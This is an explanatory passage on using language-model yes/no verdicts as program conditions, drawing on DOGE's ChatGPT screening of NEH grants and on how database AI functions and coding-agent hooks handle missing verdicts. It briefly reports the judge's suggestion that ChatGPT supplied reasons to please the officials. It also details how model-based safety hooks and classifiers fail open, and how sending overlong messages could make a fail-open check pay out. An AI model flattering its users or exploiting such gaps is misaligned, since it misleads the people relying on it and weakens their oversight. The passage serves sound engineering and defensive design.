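In comparisons by Lukassen and colleagues, a new prompt layout changed about 5% of verdicts, though that figure may not carry over to a refund condition. A paraphrase changes the words as well as the look of a prompt, so it probably usually matters at least as much. Testers reword a condition on purpose to see which verdicts change.

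### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

In March 2025, US government staff used ChatGPT more than a thousand times to answer a question that had nearly all these gaps. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the federal agency that funds work by historians, museums and archives. President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), and NEH staff had rated each award made since 2021 high, medium or low for promoting DEI, or "N/A" if they saw no risk. Then two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body that aimed to cut federal spending, took over the review.

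According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a court filing by groups that sued over the grant cuts, Justin Fox of DOGE gave ChatGPT the description of each of the 1,162 grants that staff had marked "N/A" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual reply of fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and followed by a brief explanation. He didn't tell ChatGPT what he meant by DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how it understood the term.

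People ran this procedure by hand, but it followed the logic of a natural-language condition, with a spreadsheet and two officials in place of the `if` statement. According to ASALH's *ACLS, AHA, and MLA File Motion for Summary Judgment*, a statement on the website of an association for African American history, DOGE staff entered ChatGPT's replies into a spreadsheet with a "Yes / No DEI?" column. Fox then combined the replies with the NEH staff's ratings to produce lists of grants to cancel.

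In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in the case, quotes many of ChatGPT's replies. It answered "yes" for a whaling museum, because its exhibition would be "inclusive", and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It also answered "yes" for digitizing old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, because sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It classified a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes as DEI too, but its explanation named no connection to DEI.

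The wording of the question is enough to explain many of the odd verdicts. It asked whether there was any relation at all, and preserving a museum's collection does relate to access, which relates to inclusion. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may instead have guessed what the officials were looking for and supplied reasons to please them. That is possible, but it fits poorly with the grants that ChatGPT cleared. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, found 11 grants for heating and cooling equipment in the spreadsheet, of which ChatGPT had flagged only two.

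NEH staff and Fox also had different tests in mind. The staff had asked whether a grant promoted DEI. Fox testified that he regarded any grant about a particular minority group as DEI, whether the group was defined by ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. By his test, a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust is DEI, and he defended that classification under oath. The heating system isn't DEI by either test. The sentence he gave ChatGPT stated neither test, so ChatGPT could follow it faithfully and still flag grants that Fox's own definition would have cleared.

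### Counting the grants

The final spreadsheet marked 1,057 grants as DEI. As the filing by the American Council of Learned Societies explains, that total includes every grant that NEH staff had rated high, medium or low, as well as those ChatGPT flagged. Press reports have attributed all 1,057 to ChatGPT. Rogelberg, for instance, compares the 1,057 with the 1,163 grants that went through ChatGPT, which would mean that it flagged 91%. About 400 other grants had a clean result from both the staff and ChatGPT. If all of those were among the roughly 1,160 that went through ChatGPT, then it answered "yes" for roughly 760, or about two in three.

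That is a large disagreement, since the staff had found no DEI risk in any of the 1,162. But the question and the judge both changed, so the disagreement doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. The judges also had different information. Agency staff had run the programmes and could consult the files, while ChatGPT had only a short description. Nathan Cavanaugh, Fox's team leader, confirmed that neither he nor Fox had read the applications.

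DOGE usually marked a grant for cancellation even when ChatGPT answered "no", because it treated the remaining Biden-era awards as wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. McMahon estimates that about 1,477 grants were on the "to cancel" lists and about 40 were spared. A "yes" removed any remaining chance of being spared, because Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't go on the list of grants to keep.

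### Whose verdicts they were

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful because they violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and because DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. The government had argued that if anyone had sorted grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT.

She answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", since DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and then adopted the replies as its reasons. The government couldn't point to one case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's explanation, disagreed with it and kept the grant, and Fox had testified that he agreed with some of the verdicts at issue. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and blames the software.

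McMahon wrote that it didn't matter whether the classifications were coherent, because DOGE had set out to remove grants for the ideas it saw in them. A precise definition of DEI would have produced fewer absurd answers, but the terminations would still have been unlawful. Her reasoning concerns constitutional limits on a government, so it doesn't decide who is responsible for a shop's refund condition. But like DOGE, a shop picks the model, writes the condition and acts on the answer, and it would have trouble explaining why those facts should count for less in its case.

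The government appealed the ruling on July 6, 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the lawsuit, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

### Criteria that change during grading

Deciding what an undefined term means before running anything is harder than it sounds. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) describes a tool that helps users write checks on a language model's output and compare the checks' results with their own grades. Users need criteria to grade outputs, but they also work out their criteria by grading, which the paper calls criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a user had seen, so nobody could have written them down in advance.

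This is open texture appearing within an afternoon's work, and it means that labels in the labelled set can change. In the example of 1,000 messages, the model marked 27 as refund requests that people had labelled as something else. Suppose 15 of the 27 are messages like "Can I send it back?", which the first labeller, taking the condition literally, marked as "does not ask". After reading a few dozen messages, the shop's manager decides that these customers clearly want their money back and relabels all 15.

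| | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests the model marked "true" | 95 of 100 | 110 of 115 |
| Sensitivity | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Specificity | 97.0% | 98.6% |
| Precision | 77.9% | 90.2% |

Precision has risen by 12 points, though the model's verdicts haven't changed. Part of the model's apparent error rate arose because no one had decided what "asking" meant. Precision can also fall, if the manager decides that the messages the model got "right" were never requests.

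When criteria drift, a manager who relabels the messages while looking at the model's verdicts may be influenced by them and produce labels that overstate the model's accuracy. Relabelling with the verdicts hidden helps prevent this. The criteria can still change, but they then change in response to the messages.

### Ways to narrow a condition

The simplest remedy is to define the term. The shop could extend its sentence to "the item arrived damaged, meaning that the item itself was broken, torn or not working when the customer first opened the parcel". That settles the cases of the gift box and the kettle. Whether the scratch counts still depends on how a reader understands "broken", because the words in a definition can be vague too.

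If Fox had written his definition into the prompt, ChatGPT would have cleared the heating systems. It might still have flagged the Dutch house, because the definition included groups defined by "culture", and ChatGPT's stated reason for flagging the house was that the project celebrated the culture of the Dutch colonial period. The prompt would also have listed race, gender and religion as grounds for cancelling a grant, which would have made it much easier for a colleague or a lawyer to object before anyone ran it.

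A model may also follow what it already associates with a word instead of the definition it is given. The title of one paper, *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, suggests that this sometimes happens. A programmer who means something unusual by "damaged" may do better to leave the word out and keep only the definition.

Splitting works on a different gap. Instead of one sentence with several ideas in it, the program asks several short questions and combines the verdicts in code:

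```
faulty   = M(message, "the customer describes a fault in the item itself")
on_entry = M(message, "the fault was there when the parcel was opened")
if faulty and on_entry:
    ...
```

Splitting a condition into separate questions and combining the answers in code removes ambiguity of scope, because `and`, `or` and brackets have fixed meanings. The log also shows which question produced a "no". For the NEH grants, the questions could have been whether the project studies a particular ethnic or religious group and whether it argues for a DEI policy. A study of the Uyghurs in China, which ChatGPT flagged, would plausibly have come out "yes" on the first and "no" on the second. Somebody would then have had to write down whether that combination was grounds for cancelling the grant.

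The drawback of splitting a condition is that errors add up, as they do for the refund program's two conditions. If the errors are unrelated, each of three conditions needs a sensitivity of about 98.3% for the three together to match a single condition at 95%. Narrower questions are often easier to answer, so splitting can still be more accurate overall, but the only way to tell is to count the errors on the labelled set. Splitting does not make vague words more precise, so "a fault in the item itself" still leaves open whether the scratch counts.

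Worked examples let the shop show what it means without finding a general rule. With BigQuery's `AI.IF`, the shop could write:

```
AI.IF(('The item arrived damaged: ', body),
  examples => [
    ('The mug is fine, but the box is crushed', FALSE),
    ('The kettle looks perfect but is dead', TRUE)])
```

An example in Google Cloud's documentation uses the condition that a review is emotional. "I really love this product" counts as emotional, and "The product performed extremely well" does not. The documentation then applies the condition to two new reviews, one gushing and one matter-of-fact, and gets the expected results. This is an easy test because both reviews closely resemble the examples. Neither example settles whether "It broke on my daughter's birthday and she cried" counts as emotional, since it reports strong feeling in a flat tone.

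Suppose the shop has five separate doubts about "damaged", such as whether packaging counts and whether scratches count. If each has two possible answers, the condition has 2⁵ = 32 readings. An example that settles one doubt rules out half of the remaining readings, so five examples, one for each doubt, can single out one reading. With a sixth doubt, five examples would leave two readings, and Google Cloud recommends at most five examples. An easy example, such as a mug in two pieces, rules out none, because the mug is damaged under every reading. The calculation also assumes that the model infers the intended rule from each example. From the crushed box, it might infer either that packaging doesn't count or that a message containing "is fine" is never a complaint.

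The remaining remedy is to let the model answer "cannot tell". Fox's prompt ruled this out by requiring every reply to begin with yes or no, even where the description was too short to judge. `AI.IF` has no such answer either. It returns true or false, or an empty value when the call itself fails, so a program can't treat an empty value as "the message doesn't say". The shop can get round this with another condition:

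```
if not M(message, "the message makes clear when the damage happened"):
    send_to_staff()
```

A customer who writes only "the handle has come off" now reaches a person, who can ask when it happened. This works well when a message leaves out a fact, but it helps less when the condition is vague. The message about the crushed gift box leaves out no facts, but the shop has not decided whether the condition covers such a case. If the model treats the condition as clear, it is unlikely to answer "cannot tell". The NEH question would probably have produced few "cannot tell" answers for the same reason, since even a thin description usually contains something that relates "at all".

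### The reply that human rules are vague too

A defender of these conditions can point out that people use vague rules to run most of their affairs. The law requires "reasonable" care, and a returns policy that covers "damaged goods" is just as vague when a clerk applies it. Hart saw some good in open texture, because a rule-maker who tries to settle every case in advance will decide some without knowing enough about them. Clerks are also inconsistent, and a pinned model may treat similar messages more alike than twenty clerks on different shifts would.

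Institutions that apply vague rules have ways to settle a hard case and keep the result. Suppose a park bans vehicles, a warden stops a toy car, and someone complains. A council or court decides whether the ban applies and records its reasons, and the next warden follows that decision. A bare prompt includes no record of earlier decisions, so on each call the model interprets the same condition again without access to its previous answers.

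Among the 11 heating and cooling grants, ChatGPT's reason for flagging the one to the High Point Museum in North Carolina was that better equipment would help give "diverse audiences" access to the collection. It flagged the one to the Shelburne Museum in Vermont for addressing environmental sustainability. The grant descriptions differed, and particular words in them may have affected the verdict. A person who had already let several boiler grants through would probably still have noticed that these were similar, and either let them through too or reconsidered the earlier ones.

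The NEH had ways to handle disputed cases, and its history strengthens the defender's point in one respect. Expert panels, agency staff and an outside council normally assess an application before the chair decides. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, looked at the spreadsheet without knowing that ChatGPT had written its explanations. On April 1, 2025, he told Fox in an email that there was no justification for cancelling a grant whose explanation showed no DEI component. The model had no means of settling its own borderline verdicts. McDonald's ruling was a sensible way to settle them, but Fox and Cavanaugh rejected it.

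A shop can build a modest version of the guidance a clerk has. Staff collect the messages on which they and the model disagree, someone with authority decides what should happen, and the decision goes into the definition or the list of examples. The prompt has room for only five examples, so the record of decisions will soon outgrow it. Some decisions can move into ordinary code, where a check such as `category == "plants"` sends every fern to a person. Each edit to the condition can also change the model's answers on other messages, so the shop has to run the labelled set again after every decision. After a year of this, the condition is far better specified than "the item arrived damaged", but a manager can no longer check it at a glance.

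## How a condition can fail without an error

If a programmer compares an amount with the word "fifty" instead of the number 50, Python stops the program and reports the faulty line. No money moves, and someone has to fix the line before the program can continue. Many ordinary bugs are this obvious. A wrong verdict from the model almost never stops the program, because true and false both lead to branches that the programmer wrote on purpose. The program keeps running, and its log looks like that of a normal run.

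The model may read the message and give the wrong answer, which a team can find only by comparing the model's answers with people's labels. Alternatively, no usable answer may arrive, and software may supply one instead. Missing answers are easier to detect because a program can count them without knowing the right answers.

A call can return no usable answer for many reasons. The shop may have used up its quota (the number of calls its provider allows in a given period), or the provider may be having an outage. A message may be too long for the model, or so abusive that the model refuses to process it. The model may also reply with text that the parser can't read.

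### How a missing verdict becomes a branch

Suppose `M` returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", whenever a call fails. An `if` statement treats `None` like false, so the refund program sends the message to staff. Engineers say a program fails closed if it blocks the action on an error, as this one does, and fails open if it lets the action proceed.

The shop never decided that its program should fail closed. That followed from the wording of its conditions, and a different wording can reverse it. Suppose the shop adds a fraud check:

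```
if not M(message, "the claim looks fraudulent"):
    pay_refund()
```

In Python, `not None` is true, so during an outage this code pays every claim that reaches it. If the programmer had written `if M(message, "the claim looks genuine")` instead, it would pay none. The two versions behave almost identically when there is no outage, so a reviewer would have little reason to prefer one.

The same thing happens when a program reads the model's text directly. If the model refuses to answer, the test `answer == "yes"` evaluates to false, while `answer != "no"` evaluates to true.

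Failing open is especially risky when the sender can cause the failure. A customer who discovers that overlong messages get no verdict can paste in two hundred pages of text and collect the refund. But failing closed during an outage makes every deserving customer wait for a member of staff until the outage ends.

### What the database functions return

BigQuery's `AI.IF` returns NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, when a call fails for any reason, including an exceeded quota or an unavailable model. The `max_error_ratio` setting determines what share of rows may fail before the whole query fails. The default is 1.0, so a query over 1,000 messages succeeds even if 999 calls fail, and stops with an error only if all 1,000 do. The setting isn't available in the cost-saving mode, in which a small local model handles most of the rows.

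In December 2025, an error on one row still stopped a Snowflake query by default, and users had to change a session setting to let the query continue, according to Snowflake's *Error handling for Cortex AI Functions* (2025). The 2026_02 package of changes then made Snowflake's main AI functions, including `AI_FILTER`, return NULL instead of raising an error. The package is now generally enabled, as the title of Snowflake's *2026_02 Bundle (Generally enabled)* indicates. Functions in an older family keep their previous behaviour, so two queries in the same account can respond differently to the same outage.

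Snowflake's *2026_02 Bundle (Enabled by default)* rates the impact of the change as "Low". That seems fair for a query that collects product reviews, but the impact is greater for a nightly job that picks out refund requests. Before the change, the job crashed during an outage and somebody investigated. Now it finishes on time with a shorter list, even though nobody has edited the query.

The vendor has a good reason for this default, since a single bad row shouldn't stop a large query. Snowflake's *Smarter AI Queries* (2026) describes customers who process hundreds of millions of rows daily. If one call in a million fails, a run over 100 million rows will have about 100 failures, and a job that stopped at the first error would have effectively no chance (e^−100) of finishing. At the same failure rate, a job over 1,000 rows would finish 99.9% of the time, so the shop gains very little from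 a default that suits much larger tables.

Snowflake users can restore the old behaviour. The optional argument `return_error_details` makes the function return both a value and an error message, one of which is empty. Wrapping that call in `AI_THROW_IF_ERROR` raises the error as before. BigQuery users who want details can use a related function, `AI.GENERATE_BOOL`, which records the status of each call alongside the verdict.

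In AlloyDB, another Google database, the `ai.if` function returns NULL if the "output isn't clearly detected", according to Google Cloud's documentation as of June 2025. This covers a reply that arrives but can't be read as yes or no.

According to Oracle's *AI Filter Function*, the function returns true only if the model responds "yes" and treats any other response as false. A refusal therefore produces the same result as a considered "no".

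To see how well this can hide a problem, suppose that 4% of the replies for the labelled set of 1,000 messages, spread evenly across the set, are unusable and are converted to false.

| | All replies usable | 4% of replies become false |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Specificity | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| Accuracy | 96.8% | 96.5% |

Specificity improves slightly, because a reply that is converted to false can't cause a false alarm. Accuracy hardly changes. Only sensitivity falls noticeably, and a team can't measure it on live traffic without labelling messages.

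### Forty messages that belong to neither side

When a function does return NULL, SQL treats the result as unknown, the third truth value in its logic alongside true and false. Negating unknown gives unknown. "Unknown AND false" is false, because it would be false whether the unknown part were true or false, while "unknown AND true" is unknown. A `WHERE` clause drops rows for which the condition is unknown or false.

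Suppose the shop runs its refund condition over 1,000 new messages in BigQuery and saves the verdicts in a column:

```
CREATE TABLE judged AS
SELECT *,
  AI.IF(('The customer is asking for a refund: ', body)) AS asks
FROM messages;
```

Forty calls fail. Of the other 960 messages, 117 get the verdict true and 843 get false. Here is what some common expressions do with them:

| Expression | Result |
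|---|---|
| `WHERE asks` | 117 messages |
| `WHERE NOT asks` | 843 messages |
| `CASE WHEN asks THEN 'refunds' ELSE 'general' END` | 117 refunds, 883 general |
| `CASE WHEN NOT asks THEN 'general' ELSE 'refunds' END` | 157 refunds, 843 general |

Neither the query nor its negation returns the 40 messages. An analyst who gives one list to the refund team and the other to the general team omits 40 customers, though both lists look complete. The `CASE` expressions assign every customer to a team, but `ELSE` catches everything that isn't true, including unknowns. The two versions in the table are therefore equivalent only when every message has a verdict. With 40 verdicts missing, they send the same customers to different teams.

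The share of refund requests also depends on how the analyst calculates it. Dividing by all 1,000 messages gives 11.7%, while averaging the column gives 12.2% because SQL averages skip NULLs. Neither figure is reliable if failures depend on what the messages contain. Customers with complaints may write longer and ruder messages, which are more likely to exceed a length limit or provoke a refusal. The verdicts establish only that a complete run would have returned between 117 and 157 trues.

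The check is to count all three outcomes and compare their sum with the number of rows:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) AS total,
       COUNTIF(asks) AS trues,
       COUNTIF(NOT asks) AS falses,
       COUNTIF(asks IS NULL) AS missing
FROM judged;
```

The result should read 1,000, 117, 843 and 40. An analyst who counts only the trues and falses will get 960 and know that something is wrong. Saving the verdicts first matters because running `AI.IF` once for the query and again for its negation makes the model answer every message twice, and a message can then end up on both lists or fail in only one of the two runs.

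Snowflake says an advantage of NULLs is that failed rows are easy to exclude, and its sample query excludes them with `IS NOT NULL`. This is harmless if the query's author has already counted the failed rows, but excluding them before counting removes the only evidence of the failures. Adding up the trues and falses can't reveal failures in a function that follows Oracle's rule, because the total is always 1,000.

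### Hooks that let the action through

In a coding agent, a missing verdict can determine whether a command runs. Claude Code's prompt hooks send a sentence to a model and expect `"ok": true` or `"ok": false` within 30 seconds by default. Agent hooks, an experimental type that can read files and search the code before deciding, have 60 seconds.

According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, if a hook fails or times out, Claude Code carries out the action anyway on most events, so a hook with a mistyped file path blocks nothing. A script that exits with code 1, the usual Unix signal for an error, doesn't stop the action unless it also prints a valid decision to block, whereas code 2 does. If a hook fails before a tool call, the call still goes through the normal permission rules, which may ask the user. The user also sees an error notice for some failures.

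Since version 2.1.295, a user can set `onFailure` to `"block"`, which makes a failed or timed-out hook stop the action. The setting is available only for hooks that run a script or contact a web service, not for prompt and agent hooks, the two types in which a model makes the judgement.

A team that wants a natural-language condition to fail closed therefore has to write a script that calls the model itself, and set `onFailure` on that script. Even then, Claude Code doesn't count plain text from a script as a failure. If the model replies "I can't help with that" and the script prints the reply and exits normally, the hook returns no decision and the action goes ahead, so the script has to exit with code 2 for everything except a clear approval.

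The same product has a model-evaluated check with the opposite default. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. If the classifier's response doesn't parse, or if a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request, Claude Code blocks the action and ignores a hook that tells the agent to try again. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use this mode from August 14, 2026.

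The difference makes some sense, because auto mode replaces a person's approval, and letting unreviewed actions through would leave nothing in place of that approval. Hooks supplement the permission rules and often do minor jobs such as formatting code. Anthropic makes an exception for callback hooks, which developers write when they build Claude Code into their own software. If a callback hook that runs before a tool call or a user's prompt times out, Claude Code blocks the call or prompt, because the callback may be a policy gate that "must not fail open".

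Blocking isn't always the safe choice. When a hook checks whether all tasks are complete before the agent stops, blocking sends the agent back to work. But the agent can't repair a hook that won't run, so `onFailure` has no effect on the stop event.

A hook can also return a correct verdict that has no effect. Users can attach a prompt hook to the moment when Claude Code is about to ask for permission, but `"ok": false` does nothing there. Even if the model correctly judges that a command breaks the team's rule, the permission request still proceeds. Users would not find this problem by rereading the condition, but a quick test that deliberately triggers the rule would reveal it.

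### The survey that sometimes didn't go out

The Information reported in late 2025 that Salesforce, a business-software company, was telling customers that its agent product, Agentforce, sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. According to Longport's summary of the report, the home-security company Vivint used Agentforce to support 2.5 million customers and had instructed it to send a satisfaction survey at the end of every conversation. Agentforce sometimes didn't send the survey, and the report gives no cause.

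Vivint had put the rule in the agent's instructions, so no code branched on the model's answer. The failure is similar, though, because a conversation without a survey looks like any other finished conversation. One plausible explanation is that the model omitted the instruction. Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's chief technology officer, said models start to omit instructions when given more than eight.

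Vivint and Salesforce fixed the problem with "deterministic triggers", ordinary code that sends the survey every time. This was the right repair because software already records when a conversation ends, so no judgement is needed. Vivint could also have found the missing surveys by comparing the number sent with the number of conversations closed, the same arithmetic as for the 40 missing messages.

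Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI unit, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the company uses language models for conversation and intent, and deterministic steps where accuracy matters. Salesforce denies losing faith in the models. Thattai said that in finance or healthcare, "90% consistency is not okay". If a process had five required steps and each ran 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would run only 59% of the time.

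### Making missing verdicts visible

The first remedy is a third branch:

```
verdict = M(message, "the claim looks fraudulent")
if verdict is None:
    retry_or_send_to_staff(message)
elif verdict:
    send_to_fraud_team(message)
else:
    pay_refund()
```

The wording of the condition no longer determines what happens in an outage. The right response depends on why the call failed. After an outage or an exceeded quota, trying again in a few minutes will probably work. A message that is too long will fail again, so it should go straight to a person. The program needs the error message to tell these cases apart, which is a reason to use the functions that return one.

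A second measure is an error budget, a limit on the share of missing verdicts that a team will accept. In BigQuery it can be a single argument, `max_error_ratio`. Google Cloud's example sets it to 0.05, which wouldn't have caught the shop's 40 failures, because they were only 4% of its messages. The limit should be based on the usual failure rate. If 1% of calls fail on a normal day, a run of 1,000 messages has about 10 failures, give or take 3. A limit of 2% would stop only about one normal run in 600, assuming that calls fail independently, and would easily catch 40 failures. Crossing the limit stops the whole query, and the shop may have to pay again for the calls that worked, so smaller batches are cheaper to repeat.

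Where software turns failures into false, there are no missing verdicts to count. A team can then watch the share of trues. On the labelled set, the model answered "true" for 12.2% of messages. If live messages are similar, chance alone moves that share from day to day by a standard deviation of

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 1,000) ≈ 1 percentage point

An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the share drops below about 9.1%. About a quarter of all calls would have to fail for failures alone to lower the expected share that far, so the alarm will catch a serious outage but miss a 4% failure rate. It can also go off for other reasons, such as a week with few complaints or an unannounced change of model.

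Known-answer probes test the condition directly. Every few minutes, the program submits a message with a clear answer, such as "I want my money back", and raises an alarm if the result isn't "true". Under Oracle's rule, a probe whose correct answer is "false" can't detect failures, because it passes even if every reply is unusable. One probe reveals a complete outage, but if only 4% of calls fail at random, the shop needs 74 probes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, since 0.96⁷⁴ is just under 0.05.

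Probes should be about as long as real messages, or they will keep passing while long messages fail. They also have to bypass any cache, which would keep returning an earlier correct answer while the model is down.

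## What happens when the model behind a condition changes

Suppose the shop tested its refund program in spring and nobody has edited it since. In autumn, the program starts sending claims about cracked mugs to the staff queue, although it used to pay such claims. With ordinary software, an engineer would look for a change in the code, the libraries or the data. Here the engineer also has to consider whether the model has changed, because another company owns it and can replace it without touching the shop's files.

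### How the model changes under an unchanged program

The clearest case is an alias, a model name that the provider can point to a newer model. According to Google's changelog for its Gemini service, the alias `gemini-flash-latest` switched to `gemini-3-flash-preview` on January 21, 2026, and to `gemini-3.5-flash` on May 19. A program that used the alias from New Year to the end of May would have run on three models. Google promised in *Continuing to bring you our latest models* to email customers two weeks before each such switch.

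An exact model name gives more protection, but the provider can still send requests for it to a different model. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` now went to `gemini-3.8-flash`, and requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash`. It had released Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks earlier. In September, Google had told customers that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) reported that Google gave that notice on November 2. From December 1, requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` would go to `gemini-3.8-flash`, a newer model from a different product line.

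According to Firerun, a trade site for developers, a silent reroute is worse than a shutdown because a shutdown causes errors on the first day, while a rerouted program keeps getting answers. That is true for a program that handles errors well. But if the shop's fraud check fails open, a shutdown makes the program pay every claim, so the shop would be better off with the reroute.

Some customers don't specify a model in their `AI.IF` queries. BigQuery then picks one to suit the query, so the model can change if Google changes the choice or someone edits the query. The function also has a cost-saving mode that trains a small model for the job. According to Google Cloud, this training needs about 3,000 rows of input, so the verdict on one message may depend on which other messages are in the table. The mode also needs embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each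 text. If the table generates embeddings automatically, BigQuery can use the mode even when the query doesn't request it. Turning on automatic embeddings to improve search may therefore also change who gets a refund.

The vendor's hidden prompt can change too. `AI.IF` restructures the customer's prompt before sending it to the model, and Google could revise that step while the condition and the model name stay the same. A prompt's layout alone can change the model's answers, so a revision to that step could matter as much as a small model update. The provider can also change the serving software, which batches requests, runs the arithmetic and selects tokens.

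### How long a pinned version lasts

A pinned version protects a program from alias switches until the provider retires that version. OpenAI publishes its notice periods on its deprecations page, Anthropic in *Model deprecations*, and Amazon in AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies. Google instead announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out, according to its *model versions* page.

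| Provider | Minimum notice | After the final date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |
| AWS, for models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026 | 6 months for most models, 45 days for some | Requests fail |
| Google | 2 weeks for "latest" aliases, no general minimum for named models | Requests fail or go to a newer model |

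OpenAI's rule is to give six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, but it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. That is only three months' notice, and OpenAI gives no reason for the difference. AWS promises at least six months' notice for older Bedrock models in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Under both its old and new policies, however, a customer may lose access to a retiring model after 15 days without using it. A condition that runs only at the end of each month could therefore stop working well before the official shutdown date.

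A pinned model version stays available for about a year. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the date in its identifier, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, after 14 months. Ayyagari tested how often Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdicts between runs. Nobody can now repeat that test on Anthropic's own service, or use a retired model there to rerun an old decision. Partner-operated platforms set their own retirement dates.

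### Counting flips

A flip is a change of verdict on the same input with the same wording, and the flip rate between two versions is the share of inputs on which their verdicts differ. Suppose the shop runs 500 labelled messages through the old model and its replacement:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 471 | 9 | 480 |
| Old model wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
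| Total | 481 | 19 | 500 |

Accuracy rises only from 96.0% to 96.2%, but 19 messages now go down a different branch, a flip rate of 3.8%. If the shop handles 10,000 similar messages a month, about 380 customers will get a different result than they would have with the old model.

The direction of the flips also matters. Suppose the condition is "the item arrived damaged", the ten corrections are all claims the old model wrongly rejected, and the nine new errors are all claims the new model wrongly accepts. Then all 19 flips go from false to true, and the shop may pay up to 19 more claims per 500, even though accuracy rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

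Accuracy does put limits on the flip rate. When the only verdicts are true and false, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The smallest possible flip rate is therefore the difference between the two error rates, and the largest is their sum, which occurs when the two models never make the same mistake:

|old error rate − new error rate| ≤ flip rate ≤ old error rate + new error rate

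With error rates of 4.0% and 3.8%, the flip rate can be anywhere from 0.2% to 7.8%.

The shop can count flips without labels, so it can use as many live messages as it is willing to pay for. People then only have to read the messages on which the models disagree, but they will miss the ten in the table that both models got wrong. Some flips would have occurred without any update, so the shop should run the old model twice and count the flips between those runs separately before it applies a statistical test to the difference.

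### Why a better model can break a working condition

A programmer who tunes a condition tunes it to one model's behavior. Suppose the old model accepted too many damage claims, so someone added "Answer no if there is any doubt". This sentence had only a modest effect on the old model, and the result was about right. A new model that follows instructions more closely may find some doubt in almost every message and send nearly everyone to staff. The new model is following the sentence as written, but the shop never had to work out what it literally required while the old model followed it loosely.

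Thresholds have the same problem. Suppose a new model ranks every message in the same order as the old one but is less confident, so that the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are halved. At the shop's threshold of 90%, every message that used to score between 90% and 98.8% changes from true to false, and the shop would have to lower its threshold to 75% to restore the old behaviour. This can happen even if the new probabilities are more accurate.

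A forced move to a new model can also remove a setting that a program relies on. Anthropic removed the `temperature` setting from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026, and a request that includes it now returns an error. On earlier versions of the interface, its newer models reject any value other than the default. If a shop had set the temperature to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then changed only the model's name to the recommended replacement, every request would return an error instead of a verdict. The program's next step would depend on how it handles a missing verdict.

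### Evidence from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In one test, each version had to answer yes or no when asked whether a number was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse.

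However, all 500 numbers in that test were prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that such a test can't distinguish mathematical skill from a habit of answering "yes". When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their test and reported that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, so the two groups still disagreed about how good the March version had been. The dispute matters less for a program that branches on the answer, because almost every answer about a prime number had flipped. If Narayanan and Kapoor were right, the flip rate on a balanced set came close to its upper limit while accuracy hardly changed.

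The study also reported that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as returned fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites this as drift without a version change, but the two versions had separate dated names, so only customers who used the alias moved without choosing to. This drop, too, depended on the scoring, because the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the test counted as a failure. With the marks removed, it scored 70%, higher than in March. The marks would still have broken a customer's program if its parser expected bare code, and similar marks around an answer would break a program that expects the bare word "yes".

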